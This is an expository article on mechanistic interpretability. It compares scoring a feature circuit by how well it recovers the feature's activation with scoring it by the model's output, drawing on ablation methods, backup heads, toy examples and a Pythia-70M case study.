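# Evaluating circuits that explain a feature's activation: faithfulness to the feature and faithfulness to the model's output

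## Features, circuits and the two scores

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of it is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, usually a small one, that a researcher proposes as the explanation of something the network computes. Most often this is a behaviour visible from outside, like finishing a sentence with the right name, but it can also be an internal quantity, such as the activation of a feature. A feature is a number inside the network that goes up when the text has some property, such as the current word being inside square brackets. A researcher can ask why a particular feature became active on a particular sentence.

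There are two ways to score a circuit proposed as an explanation of a feature's activation. After switching off the rest of the network, one can check whether the feature still becomes active or whether the model still gives the same output. Both scores use the same arithmetic, but they can differ completely.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and starts each token off with a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer holds an attention block, whose heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither overwrites what it receives. If r(i) is the vector at one position after layer i, then

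r(i) = r(i−1) + attention(i) + MLP(i)

and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The state at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of every earlier block, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out. Circuit analysis leans heavily on that fact, because a sum has terms and one can ask how much each term contributed.

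After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling them to add up to one gives the model's probabilities for the next token, so the difference between two logits, called the logit difference, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, finishes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". They subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary", the right answer. The average difference over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, although the right name's average probability was only 49%. The logit difference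 ignores the probability the model gives to all other tokens.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual neurons are awkward units for an explanation, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rewrites a model's internal state in other units. It takes a state x and computes, for each of its many units, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. That is the unit's pre-activation. A ReLU function then turns negative values into zero, and the result is the activation f_i(x). Each unit also has a direction v_i in the model's state space, and together the units approximate the original state:

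x = f_1(x)·v_1 + f_2(x)·v_2 + … + b + ε(x)

Here b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the error, the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation, and the penalty keeps most units at zero on any one token.

The error is not always small. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small research model, and found that the errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the states. They kept ε(x) in the graph as a separate error node alongside the feature nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely hurt the model's performance. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, dropped the error nodes from their circuits, reasoning that nobody can interpret them.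 Error nodes leave part of a circuit unexplained, but without them the circuit runs on a slightly different model.

A transcoder has nearly the same equations as an autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output as a sparse sum of directions, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the state it was given. Transcoders are useful because an ordinary MLP puts many nonlinear neurons between an early feature and a later one. With a transcoder in the MLP's place, the path between them runs through a few active units. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues listed the vocabulary tokens that make the largest direct contributions to the activation of one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk",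 "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European, mostly Polish, surnames. Transcoders also have error nodes for the part of the MLP's output that they fail to predict.

A researcher can also define a feature without either device, by choosing a direction v and projecting the state onto it. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) does this with a direction for refusing harmful requests. Such a projection has no ReLU, so it can be negative.

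### Running a circuit by itself

The nodes of a model's graph may be attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or features and error nodes. Each node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes have added to the residual stream, so every earlier node has an edge to every later one, and the number of edges grows quickly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, with only heads and MLPs as nodes. A circuit keeps a small share of the graph. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object identification task has 26 attention heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

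Testing a circuit means running the model with only the circuit intact, which requires a pair of inputs. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should predict "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores every node's output, then runs it on the clean input. During this second run, edges inside the circuit carry whatever their source node currently computes, while edges outside it carry the values stored from the corrupted run. If the circuit contains every edge, this is the clean run, and if it contains none, it is equivalent to the corrupted run.

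Some studies do the opposite and insert clean values for the circuit into a corrupted run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the two procedures differ because a stored clean value can contain information that reached the node through edges outside the circuit. The circuit is then credited with effects that those other edges produced. A similar problem arises when researchers keep all of a node's outgoing edges because one of them belongs to the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this practice raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

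Ablation replaces a component's value to remove its contribution. Zero ablation sets the value to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later nodes depend on the component's usual output as a sort of constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, which keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies. For the task with the names, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but erased the information about which name appeared twice. Resampling ablation uses the component's value from another run, normally the corrupted one. Its advantage is that the component actually takes that value on some input.

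Researchers usually recommend mean or resampling ablation, but zero ablation sometimes works better. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested their search method on two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms. The method did poorly when it replaced activations with resampled values but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Miller and colleagues conclude from a wider set of comparisons that a circuit's score reflects the researcher's choice of ablation as well as the circuit. The score also depends on the corrupted input. If that input changes "keys" to "key", the two runs differ only in grammatical number, so a circuit can pass while leaving out everything that makes the model expect a verb there.

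### One formula, two targets

Let m be any number that one can read off during a run. Write m(clean) and m(corrupted) for its values in the two full runs, and m(C) for its value when only the circuit C is intact. The recovery formula is

F(C) = (m(C) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means it restores the clean value. The score can exceed 1 when the ablation has removed something that was lowering m, and it can also fall below 0. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that recover at least 85%, and later papers have adopted this threshold.

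Marks and colleagues replace the corrupted run in the formula with a run in which every node is mean-ablated. They also average m over the dataset before dividing once. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living and non-living things, instead computes the ratio for each pair of inputs and then averages the ratios. Averaging ratios can give a lot of weight to pairs on which the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

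Upstream faithfulness is F(C) with the target feature's activation as m. It measures how much of the activation comes back when only the circuit before the feature is intact. Output faithfulness is F(C) with an output measure as m, such as the logit difference.

Suppose a feature's activation is 8 and the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, and they are 0 and −1 in the corrupted run. With only the circuit intact, the activation is 2 and the logit difference is 2.8. Upstream faithfulness is then 2/8, or 0.25, and output faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Anyone who looked only at the output would call this an excellent circuit, but it fails to account for three quarters of the feature's activation.

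If a circuit stops at the feature and every edge outside it carries corrupted values, the feature's value can't reach the logits, so output faithfulness is zero however well the circuit accounts for the feature. To get a meaningful score, the researcher has to extend the circuit to the logits or let the later layers recompute from the values they receive.

The two names are descriptive labels that no paper coined. The literature has no standard pair of terms, but two papers draw roughly the same distinction. Ge and colleagues call circuits for intermediate features "local" and circuits for logits "end-to-end". Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divide the network at a chosen direction into a "reconstruction" circuit before it and a "transmission" circuit after it.

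### Completeness

A circuit can restore the target even when other parts of the model can also produce it. Wang and colleagues give the toy example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, whose outputs are combined by an OR. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but removing either one doesn't change the model's output.

Completeness measures what happens on removal. Let m(without C) be the value of m when the circuit receives corrupted values and everything else is left to run. Then

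N(C) = (m(clean) − m(without C)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

and N(C) is 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as corrupting the whole input. In the toy case it is 0 for either circuit. Like F, it works for both targets: with the activation as m, it measures how far the feature falls when the proposed cause is gone.

Papers report this on different scales, which makes their scores harder to compare. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu use N(C) as written. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use the same form but call it "kill", with 1 as the ideal. Marks and colleagues report completeness, the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, for which the ideal is 0. With the same baseline, completeness equals 1 − N(C), so a completeness of 0.1 in their paper corresponds to a necessity of 0.9 in the others.

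The original definition, from Wang and colleagues, is more demanding than any of these. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model should leave about the same performance. There are too many subsets to check them all, so they tested a sample. They found no serious gap with random subsets or whole classes of heads, but a greedy search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Backup components were one known complication. When they removed all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

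### Why the output became the default

Circuit research started from behaviours, which probably largely explains why its metrics focus on the model's output. Conmy and colleagues described the workflow of earlier studies, which starts with choosing a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric for the model's performance. They listed logit differences, probability differences, squared error and log-probability as earlier metrics, all computed from the model's output. Their own search method compares whole output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A year later, Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on six tasks, each with a logit or probability difference as its metric.

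Sparse autoencoders supplied thousands of internal quantities that someone could want explained, so they might have shifted circuit evaluation away from the model's output. Marks and colleagues made features the nodes of their circuits but kept the output as the target. Two months later, Ge and colleagues traced circuits for single features, but the benchmark that followed, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), still used the output. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues fixed m in the recovery formula as the logit difference so that different methods would be comparable, though they acknowledged in a footnote that no choice of m is perfect. The organisers of a public competition then adopted the benchmark's metrics (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

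Circuit studies in 2026 still commonly use the logit difference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether circuits need autoencoder features. They show that about 200 neurons can reach nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement, with both scores based on the logit difference. The studies in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, use it for discovery unless they state otherwise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) lists it as one of two common choices, along with the difference in probability. Vaidyanathan and colleagues (October 2026) argue that faithfulness is too narrow a test and add measures of necessity and of collateral damage to other tasks. They compute all of these measures from the logit of the correct answer minus the logit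 of the incorrect one.

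## Choosing what the circuit should explain

Circuit studies usually take the logit difference as their target, but it is the wrong target for many questions about a feature. Someone may want to know why a feature became active without caring which word the model outputs next, or want to change the output without caring what activates the feature. The table gives a target and a score for six common questions.

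| Question | What the circuit should explain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the feature fire on this input? | The feature's activation at that token | Upstream faithfulness |
| Is the feature's label right? | The activation, if the label describes what triggers the feature; the output, if it describes the feature's effect | Upstream or output faithfulness, to match the label |
| Will a detector built on the feature fire for the same reasons on new inputs? | The feature's activation on the new inputs | Upstream faithfulness of the original circuit |
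| Which components should one edit or prune to change behaviour? | An output measure of the behaviour | Completeness for editing, output faithfulness for pruning |
| How does a steering intervention reach the output? | The change that steering causes in the output | Output faithfulness, with only components from the steering layer onward |
| How does input become output through the feature? | The activation, then the output | Both |

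### What activates a feature and what it causes

A circuit meant to explain why a feature fired on a particular sentence should end at the feature, since later layers cannot affect its activation. Targeting the model's output instead would add components that matter only after the feature has fired. It could also leave out the feature if the model would have predicted the same next word without it. The corrupted input should be a similar sentence on which the feature stays inactive, because otherwise there is little activation for the circuit to recover.

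Looking at the tokens where a feature fires is often not enough to explain why it fires. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The feature fires on a variety of entities with no clear pattern. The paper's method, CircuitLens, traces the activation back through the attention heads to earlier tokens, keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions and hides the rest. The remaining tokens showed that the text had named these entities explicitly or picked them out with words such as "the", "this" or "former".

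Checking a label is harder, because a label may describe either what activates the feature or what the feature does to the output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B that had reliable descriptions of both. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. One feature fires on words about tourism, and amplifying it promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The percentage depends on how strictly one separates a topic from its associations, since tourism and Malibu count as different here. Only 7% of the features had no established connection between the two descriptions.

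*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) relates this difference to the feature's encoder vector, which determines what triggers it, and its decoder vector, which determines its effects. Removing a feature from a run subtracts only what the decoder vector added, so this common test can support a label about effects but not one about triggers, which needs a test on the activation. For a label about triggers, an upstream circuit can reveal more than a list of examples. A feature labelled "medical advice" might fire on every medical text in a sample because of the word "doctor", and a circuit that reproduces its activation would show that.

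CircuitLens can describe both the input and output sides of a feature. For the output side, it has the model generate up to 15 tokens after the feature fires and measures the feature's contribution to each new token's logit. Feature 91 in layer 21 fires on "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A label written only from the feature's activations would leave out this effect.

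Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested whether information about the output improves descriptions in general. A language model wrote one set of descriptions from the activating patterns alone, and another from those patterns plus the output tokens that the feature had influenced. They graded both sets with *FADE* (2025), which has four measures. Clarity is high if texts written to fit the description activate the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature fires more strongly on natural texts that match the description than on others, and purity is high if it fires only on matching texts. Faithfulness, which here applies to a description rather than a circuit, is high if amplifying or removing the feature changes how often the described concept appears in the model's output.

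These are averages over the ten layers tested. They include a baseline in which the language model only read texts that strongly activate the feature. All three columns use the same dataset.

| Measure | Activating patterns only | Patterns and output tokens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Responsiveness | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Purity | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Faithfulness of the description | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

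Tracing the activation back to its causes made descriptions much clearer, but adding the output tokens changed little. The largest gain came in layer 21 with a smaller dataset, where clarity rose from 0.41 to 0.52. The first three measures all concern what activates the feature, so it isn't surprising that they barely moved. The fourth concerns the output, but it didn't improve either. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Changing a single transcoder feature rarely affects the output much, so they suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. With scores this close to zero, it is hard to tell a wrong description of an effect from a correct description of a weak one. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports better results, with descriptions that combine the two kinds of evidence doing best on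 both input and output tests.

### Detectors and Mueller's trade-off

Some monitoring systems use a feature, or a direction trained to separate two kinds of text, as a detector that raises an alert when its value is high enough. Evidence is mixed on whether these detectors keep working on unfamiliar text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) cites work in which they failed simple generalisation tests and more recent studies in which they generalised well.

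A detector may fire on new texts for different reasons than on the original ones, and its accuracy doesn't show whether this has happened. To check, a researcher can take the circuit that explained the detector's value on the original texts and compute its upstream faithfulness on the new ones. If the detector still fires but the circuit's upstream faithfulness has dropped, something outside the circuit is now activating it.

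A circuit found by working back from the output may contain none of the causes of the detector's activation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares circuits for probes, which are directions trained to detect a concept, with circuits for the model's logits. For a toxicity probe, removing the roughly 244 nodes that appeared only in the probe's circuit lowered the probe's score by 0.53 but flipped none of the model's outputs. Removing the roughly 203 nodes that appeared only in the logit circuit flipped all of the outputs and changed the probe's score by 0.002.

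*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a trade-off behind such cases. A circuit restricted to nodes that measurably change the output loses the nodes that show how the model builds an abstraction out of simpler ones. This is because a node can affect a feature, and the feature can affect the output, without the node having much effect on the output. The alternative is to keep every local dependency (every node that affects some later node), but this includes far more nodes than the explanation needs, makes the graph too large to read, and probably takes much longer to compute.

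Mueller's advice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to understand how a model will generalise should keep at least some local dependencies. For editing or pruning, it may be enough to keep the components that directly affect the output.

He also suggests ways to choose which local dependencies to keep. One is to prefer the nodes that most shorten the description of what the model computes. Another is to use more varied data, so that nodes that matter for only a few inputs fall below the threshold for inclusion. His circuit for a feature that continues number sequences contained nodes that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the dataset had many citations. He recommends testing circuits on held-out data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to find them, which the detector question also requires.

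Choosing a single feature as the target makes the trade-off easier to manage. The circuit only needs to keep the local dependencies that lead to that feature, so the graph is smaller, and the researcher has chosen which abstraction to explain. The trade-off remains, though, because a node may help to build an earlier feature without measurably changing the target.

### Editing, pruning and steering

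Editing aims to change the model's behaviour, and pruning usually aims to preserve it while removing everything else, so both call for an output target. Output faithfulness suits pruning because only the circuit remains. Editing calls for completeness, because components outside a faithful circuit may act as backups. Even high completeness doesn't guarantee a good place to edit. Mueller cites earlier work in which finding the components with a causal role did not reliably identify the best parameters to update.

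Features chosen by what activates them can be poor tools for changing the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature that fires on the word "primary". At moderate strength this had no meaningful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school" over and over. Amplifying a feature that promotes the word "hair" gave coherent sentences that mentioned hair.

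Arad and colleagues looked for features of the second kind by listing the tokens that each feature's decoder vector most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt raises the probability and rank of the listed tokens. Few features scored high on both. In the Gemma-2 models, input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third.

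Discarding features with low output scores improved steering on a public benchmark. The score for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20, but only from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Both improved scores were still far below the score of about 1.07 from asking for the concept in the prompt.

A researcher may want a circuit to explain how a steering intervention works. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies interventions that change whether a model refuses a request by adding a fixed vector to its state at one layer. The steered and unsteered runs receive the same text, so everything before that layer is identical in both. Earlier components can't explain any difference between the runs, so the circuits include only edges from the steering layer onward. An upstream target would make little sense here, because the researcher supplied the vector.

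They treated the steered run as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. They defined m as the logit of the token the steered model would choose next minus the logit of the token the unsteered model would choose. They averaged the results over the positions in the response where the two choices differed, which extends the method from single next words to whole responses.

In Gemma 2 2B, about 900 of the 8,790 edges recovered 85% of the effect. The proportion of edges was similar in Llama 3.2 3B (11%) and Qwen 3 8B (8%). The edges outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves, so completeness was close to 1. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

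The circuits also partly answered the original question. Attention heads compute which tokens to attend to and what to copy from them, and steering mainly affected what they copied. Holding the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by 8.83% on average, while doing the same to the copied content reduced it by 64%. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one steering layer per model, so other behaviours may work differently.

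### From input to output through the feature

A researcher may also want to trace the whole path from the words that activate a feature to the feature's effect on the output. This requires a circuit before the feature, which can be scored with upstream faithfulness, and a circuit after it, which must be scored against an output target. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu traced both circuits for refusal and sycophancy, along with a direct circuit from input to output.

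Both scores can be good even when most of the input's influence on the output bypasses the feature. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and that restoring only the feature's clean activation in the corrupted run raises it from −1 to −0.6. A circuit after the feature that reproduces 0.36 of this 0.4 increase recovers 90% of the feature's effect. But it accounts for only 9% of the full change of 4 between the runs, and even a perfect circuit before the feature could not raise that share. The researcher therefore has to report the size of the feature's own effect on the output alongside the two scores.

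## How a circuit can match the output and miss the feature

A circuit can restore a model's output completely while the feature that it should explain stays at zero. A toy model with five quantities shows how this happens. The source u, which could be the presence of a certain word, is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. It alone determines the feature, f = 4u. A parallel component p doesn't depend on u, and is 8 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A backup component, h = max(0, 2 − 0.5f), becomes positive when f drops below 4. The output is

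L = 0.5f + p + h

which is 10 in the clean run and 2 in the corrupted run. The table gives the values for both runs and for two circuits, with everything outside each circuit held at its corrupted value.

| Run | u | f | p | h | L | Upstream faithfulness | Output faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
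| Only f, p and h intact | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Only u and f intact | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 25% |

The circuit of f, p and h omits u, the feature's only cause. Since u keeps its corrupted value, f is 0 and its contribution to the output drops from 2 to 0, but h rises from 0 to 2 and makes up the difference. The circuit of u and f reproduces the feature exactly but closes only a quarter of the gap between the two outputs.

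Removing u would not expose the problem if we measured only the output. Corrupting u in an otherwise intact model leaves L at 10, so the completeness of u is 0 when the target is the output, although it is 1 when the target is the feature.

### Parallel routes and small contributions

Taking h out of the toy model shows how much of the disagreement comes from p. The clean output is still 10, but the corrupted output is now 0. The circuit of f and p gives an output of 8, so it scores 80% on the output and still 0% on the feature. More generally, if a feature contributes a share s of the change in the output, and nothing compensates for its loss, a circuit that misses the feature completely can score as high as 1 − s. A circuit can therefore pass the common threshold of 85% while missing a feature whose share is below 15%. Most features in a large dictionary probably have much smaller shares,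 since Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that changing a single transcoder feature rarely affects the output much.

A search that keeps only nodes with a large effect on the output is even more likely to drop the nodes that activate a feature than the feature itself. Suppose a node supplies 30% of a feature's activation and the feature supplies 10% of the change in the output. If contributions simply add up, the node accounts for only 3% of that change through the feature. The search will probably drop the node, although it is one of the feature's main causes.

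Parallel routes can also differ from one input to the next. In one experiment, a Gemma model with two billion parameters had to name the first letter of words beginning with E. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two autoencoder features each contributed about ten times as much as any other feature, so a small circuit would probably include only those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, some other feature contributed the most, and its direction was usually almost unrelated to theirs. These contributions were estimated from gradients on a single task, so the experiment doesn't show how common such switching is.

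### Backup components

The backup h in the toy model has counterparts in real models, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured their effect. Removing three of the heads that copy the right name to the output changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

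Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup, when completely dormant, can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, setting h to zero has no effect in the clean run, but after u is removed, it lowers L from 10 to 8.

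In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the first method's accuracy was about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage their removal does. When they removed the primary heads but held the recovered backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell sharply.

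Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that these components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they set one or two key neurons to a series of values between their clean values and their values on a prompt with the opposite answer. If a component switched on, its response would stay flat up to some point and then rise, but most components responded linearly.

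The researchers mainly tested four models on judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 later components that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. On the task with the names in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. The fitted lines also predicted responses at intermediate values not used for fitting, but the response levelled off outside the natural range. The researchers had selected the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion that oppose the signal may be different elsewhere.

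The two accounts may differ partly because the studies use different ablations. Gong and colleagues set components to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swap in values from another prompt. In the clean run of the toy model, setting h to zero changes nothing, so h looks dormant. Replacing it with its corrupted value of 2 raises L from 10 to 12, so h seems to have been holding the output down. It also follows a straight line between f = 0 and f = 4. On either account, a circuit that omits the feature's cause can still match the output.

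Redundancy is still a problem when the target is the feature, because a feature can have redundant causes too. In an example from Mueller, two neurons can each raise a later component almost to its maximum. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, as with the parallel circuits joined by an OR.

Mueller recommends adding the opposite test, giving a component a high value on inputs where it is normally inactive. He notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, and one can then detect each separately.

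### Why effects may not carry along a chain

Mueller also gives a more general reason why the causes of a feature can be missing from a circuit for the output. Counterfactual dependence is not always transitive, so C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In his example, which he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking. But he would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so his survival doesn't depend on it.

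Mueller takes from Halpern (2016) a set of conditions that guarantee transitivity. Suppose A can take the values a1 and a2. Then C depends on A if

- a1 leads to the value b1 of B, and b1 leads to the value c1 of C;
- a2 leads to b2, and a2 and b2 together lead to c2;
- c1 and c2 are different.

The hiker's case fails the last condition because he survives with or without the boulder. Transitivity also holds if A can bring about every possible value of B and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller calls B a causal bottleneck when all the information from A must pass through it.

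He expects these conditions to be rare in neural networks. Many neurons influence B at once, so a single neuron is unlikely to determine its value, and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. The whole residual stream could serve as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret. He therefore advises treating each edge in a circuit as a local relationship, without assuming that nodes further apart affect each other.

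The argument doesn't apply to the toy model as it stands. The feature f is a bottleneck there, since u determines f and affects the output only through it. But L doesn't depend on f between 0 and 4, because h responds to f in a way that leaves L at 10 when f is lowered from 4 to 0.

The toy model becomes the hiker's case if the backup responds to u directly, with h = 2 − 2u. Every value in the table stays the same. But lowering f to 0 in the clean run while u stays at 1 now leaves h at 0, and L falls from 10 to 8. L depends on f, and f depends on u, yet corrupting u still leaves L at 10. Both faithfulness scores are the same for this model as for the original, so distinguishing the models requires a separate intervention on the feature.

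It is less clear how often this happens in real networks. The bottleneck conditions are sufficient but not necessary for effects to carry over. The point about many neurons influencing B also seems weaker for a single pair of inputs, because the rest of the network is then fixed and changing one neuron changes B by a definite amount. Exact cancellation, as in the toy model, is probably rare when all the quantities are continuous.

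Mueller anticipates this kind of objection. He replies that an effect can still become very small along the chain, and that circuit methods then apply a threshold that treats a small effect as zero. This version of the argument is more convincing, but it doesn't require transitivity to fail in the strict sense, because partial cancellation or a parallel route is enough to push a node's effect below the threshold.

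### A succession feature in Pythia-70M

Mueller's case study concerns a feature that helps Pythia-70M continue sequences. Marks and colleagues had built a circuit for texts with numbered items, where the model predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit combined a mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence with one that copies earlier list elements from the context. The sequence mechanism first appeared at a feature in the attention output of layer 3 with no incoming edges. The circuit showed that this feature helped produce "4", but not what activated it.

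Mueller ran the same method on the same data and changed only the target, from the model's prediction of the next token to the feature's activation. The new circuit contained nodes and edges that the original lacked. In one chain, features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features that fire on every comma. The next layer has features that fire only on commas within lists of numbers, and the layer after that has features for both the commas and the list elements. The new circuit also suggests that the target feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered items in general.

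This is one feature in a very small model. Mueller labelled the nodes by hand, using the texts that activate each feature and the logits that changed most when he ablated it. He reports no faithfulness score for the new circuit.

The thresholds also make the two circuits hard to compare. Mueller kept nodes whose estimated effect on the feature's activation was above 0.4, but an effect of that size on an activation is not equivalent to one on a log-probability. Some of the new nodes might have appeared in the original circuit if its threshold had been lower. A stricter comparison would give both circuits the same number of nodes and score both on the feature's activation.

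### Evaluations that supply the feature's clean value

An evaluation can hide the missing causes, for example by inserting stored clean values. If a researcher inserts the stored value of 4 for f, the circuit of f, p and h appears to score 100% on both targets. The same happens if the evaluation leaves the early layers intact and u is in one of them. A simple control is to score an empty circuit, whose upstream faithfulness should be 0. A higher score means that the evaluation is supplying some of the activation.

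An experiment on Gemma-2-2B shows how far restoring feature values can raise output faithfulness. The model had to choose a verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where "go" is right and "goes" is wrong. In every layer except the last two, researchers replaced the residual stream's error nodes at the last token with their average values. Output faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the error nodes ablated and restored selected autoencoder features to their clean values.

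Restoring only the most important feature in layer 18, which detects plural subjects, had no effect. Restoring the top 25 features in that layer raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and including the features in layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. When layers 16 to 21 were included, the top three features were enough to fully repair the damage.

The researchers suggest that the error nodes carry intermediate steps in computing these features. A model may build a feature gradually over several layers, and an autoencoder trained on a single layer may fail to capture the unfinished version. In support of this, ablating error nodes four layers at a time did the most harm in layers 14 to 17, just before the features that could repair the damage.

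The researchers also acknowledge other explanations. The error nodes may contain ordinary features that the autoencoders missed, or the restored features may cover only one of several paths from the error nodes to the output. They tried to test their idea by training a crosscoder, a kind of autoencoder that shares its features across layers, but it did not train well enough.

In a published comment, another researcher proposed a less interesting explanation, that the error may simply keep the model's state within the range that later layers normally receive. Without it, those layers would receive unusual input and fail to compute the features, even if the error carried no information about the sentence. The researchers replied that replacing the error nodes with values from a sentence of the opposite grammatical number raised the logit of the other verb, so the nodes seem to contain information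 about the sentence. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but thought that both effects could be present.

The comment suggested separating the part of the error that a linear function of the model's state can predict from the part that it can't. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an autoencoder could still learn, but accounts for a proportional share of the performance the model loses when the reconstruction replaces the original state. If restoring only the nonlinear part repaired performance on the verb task, that would favour the commenter's explanation.

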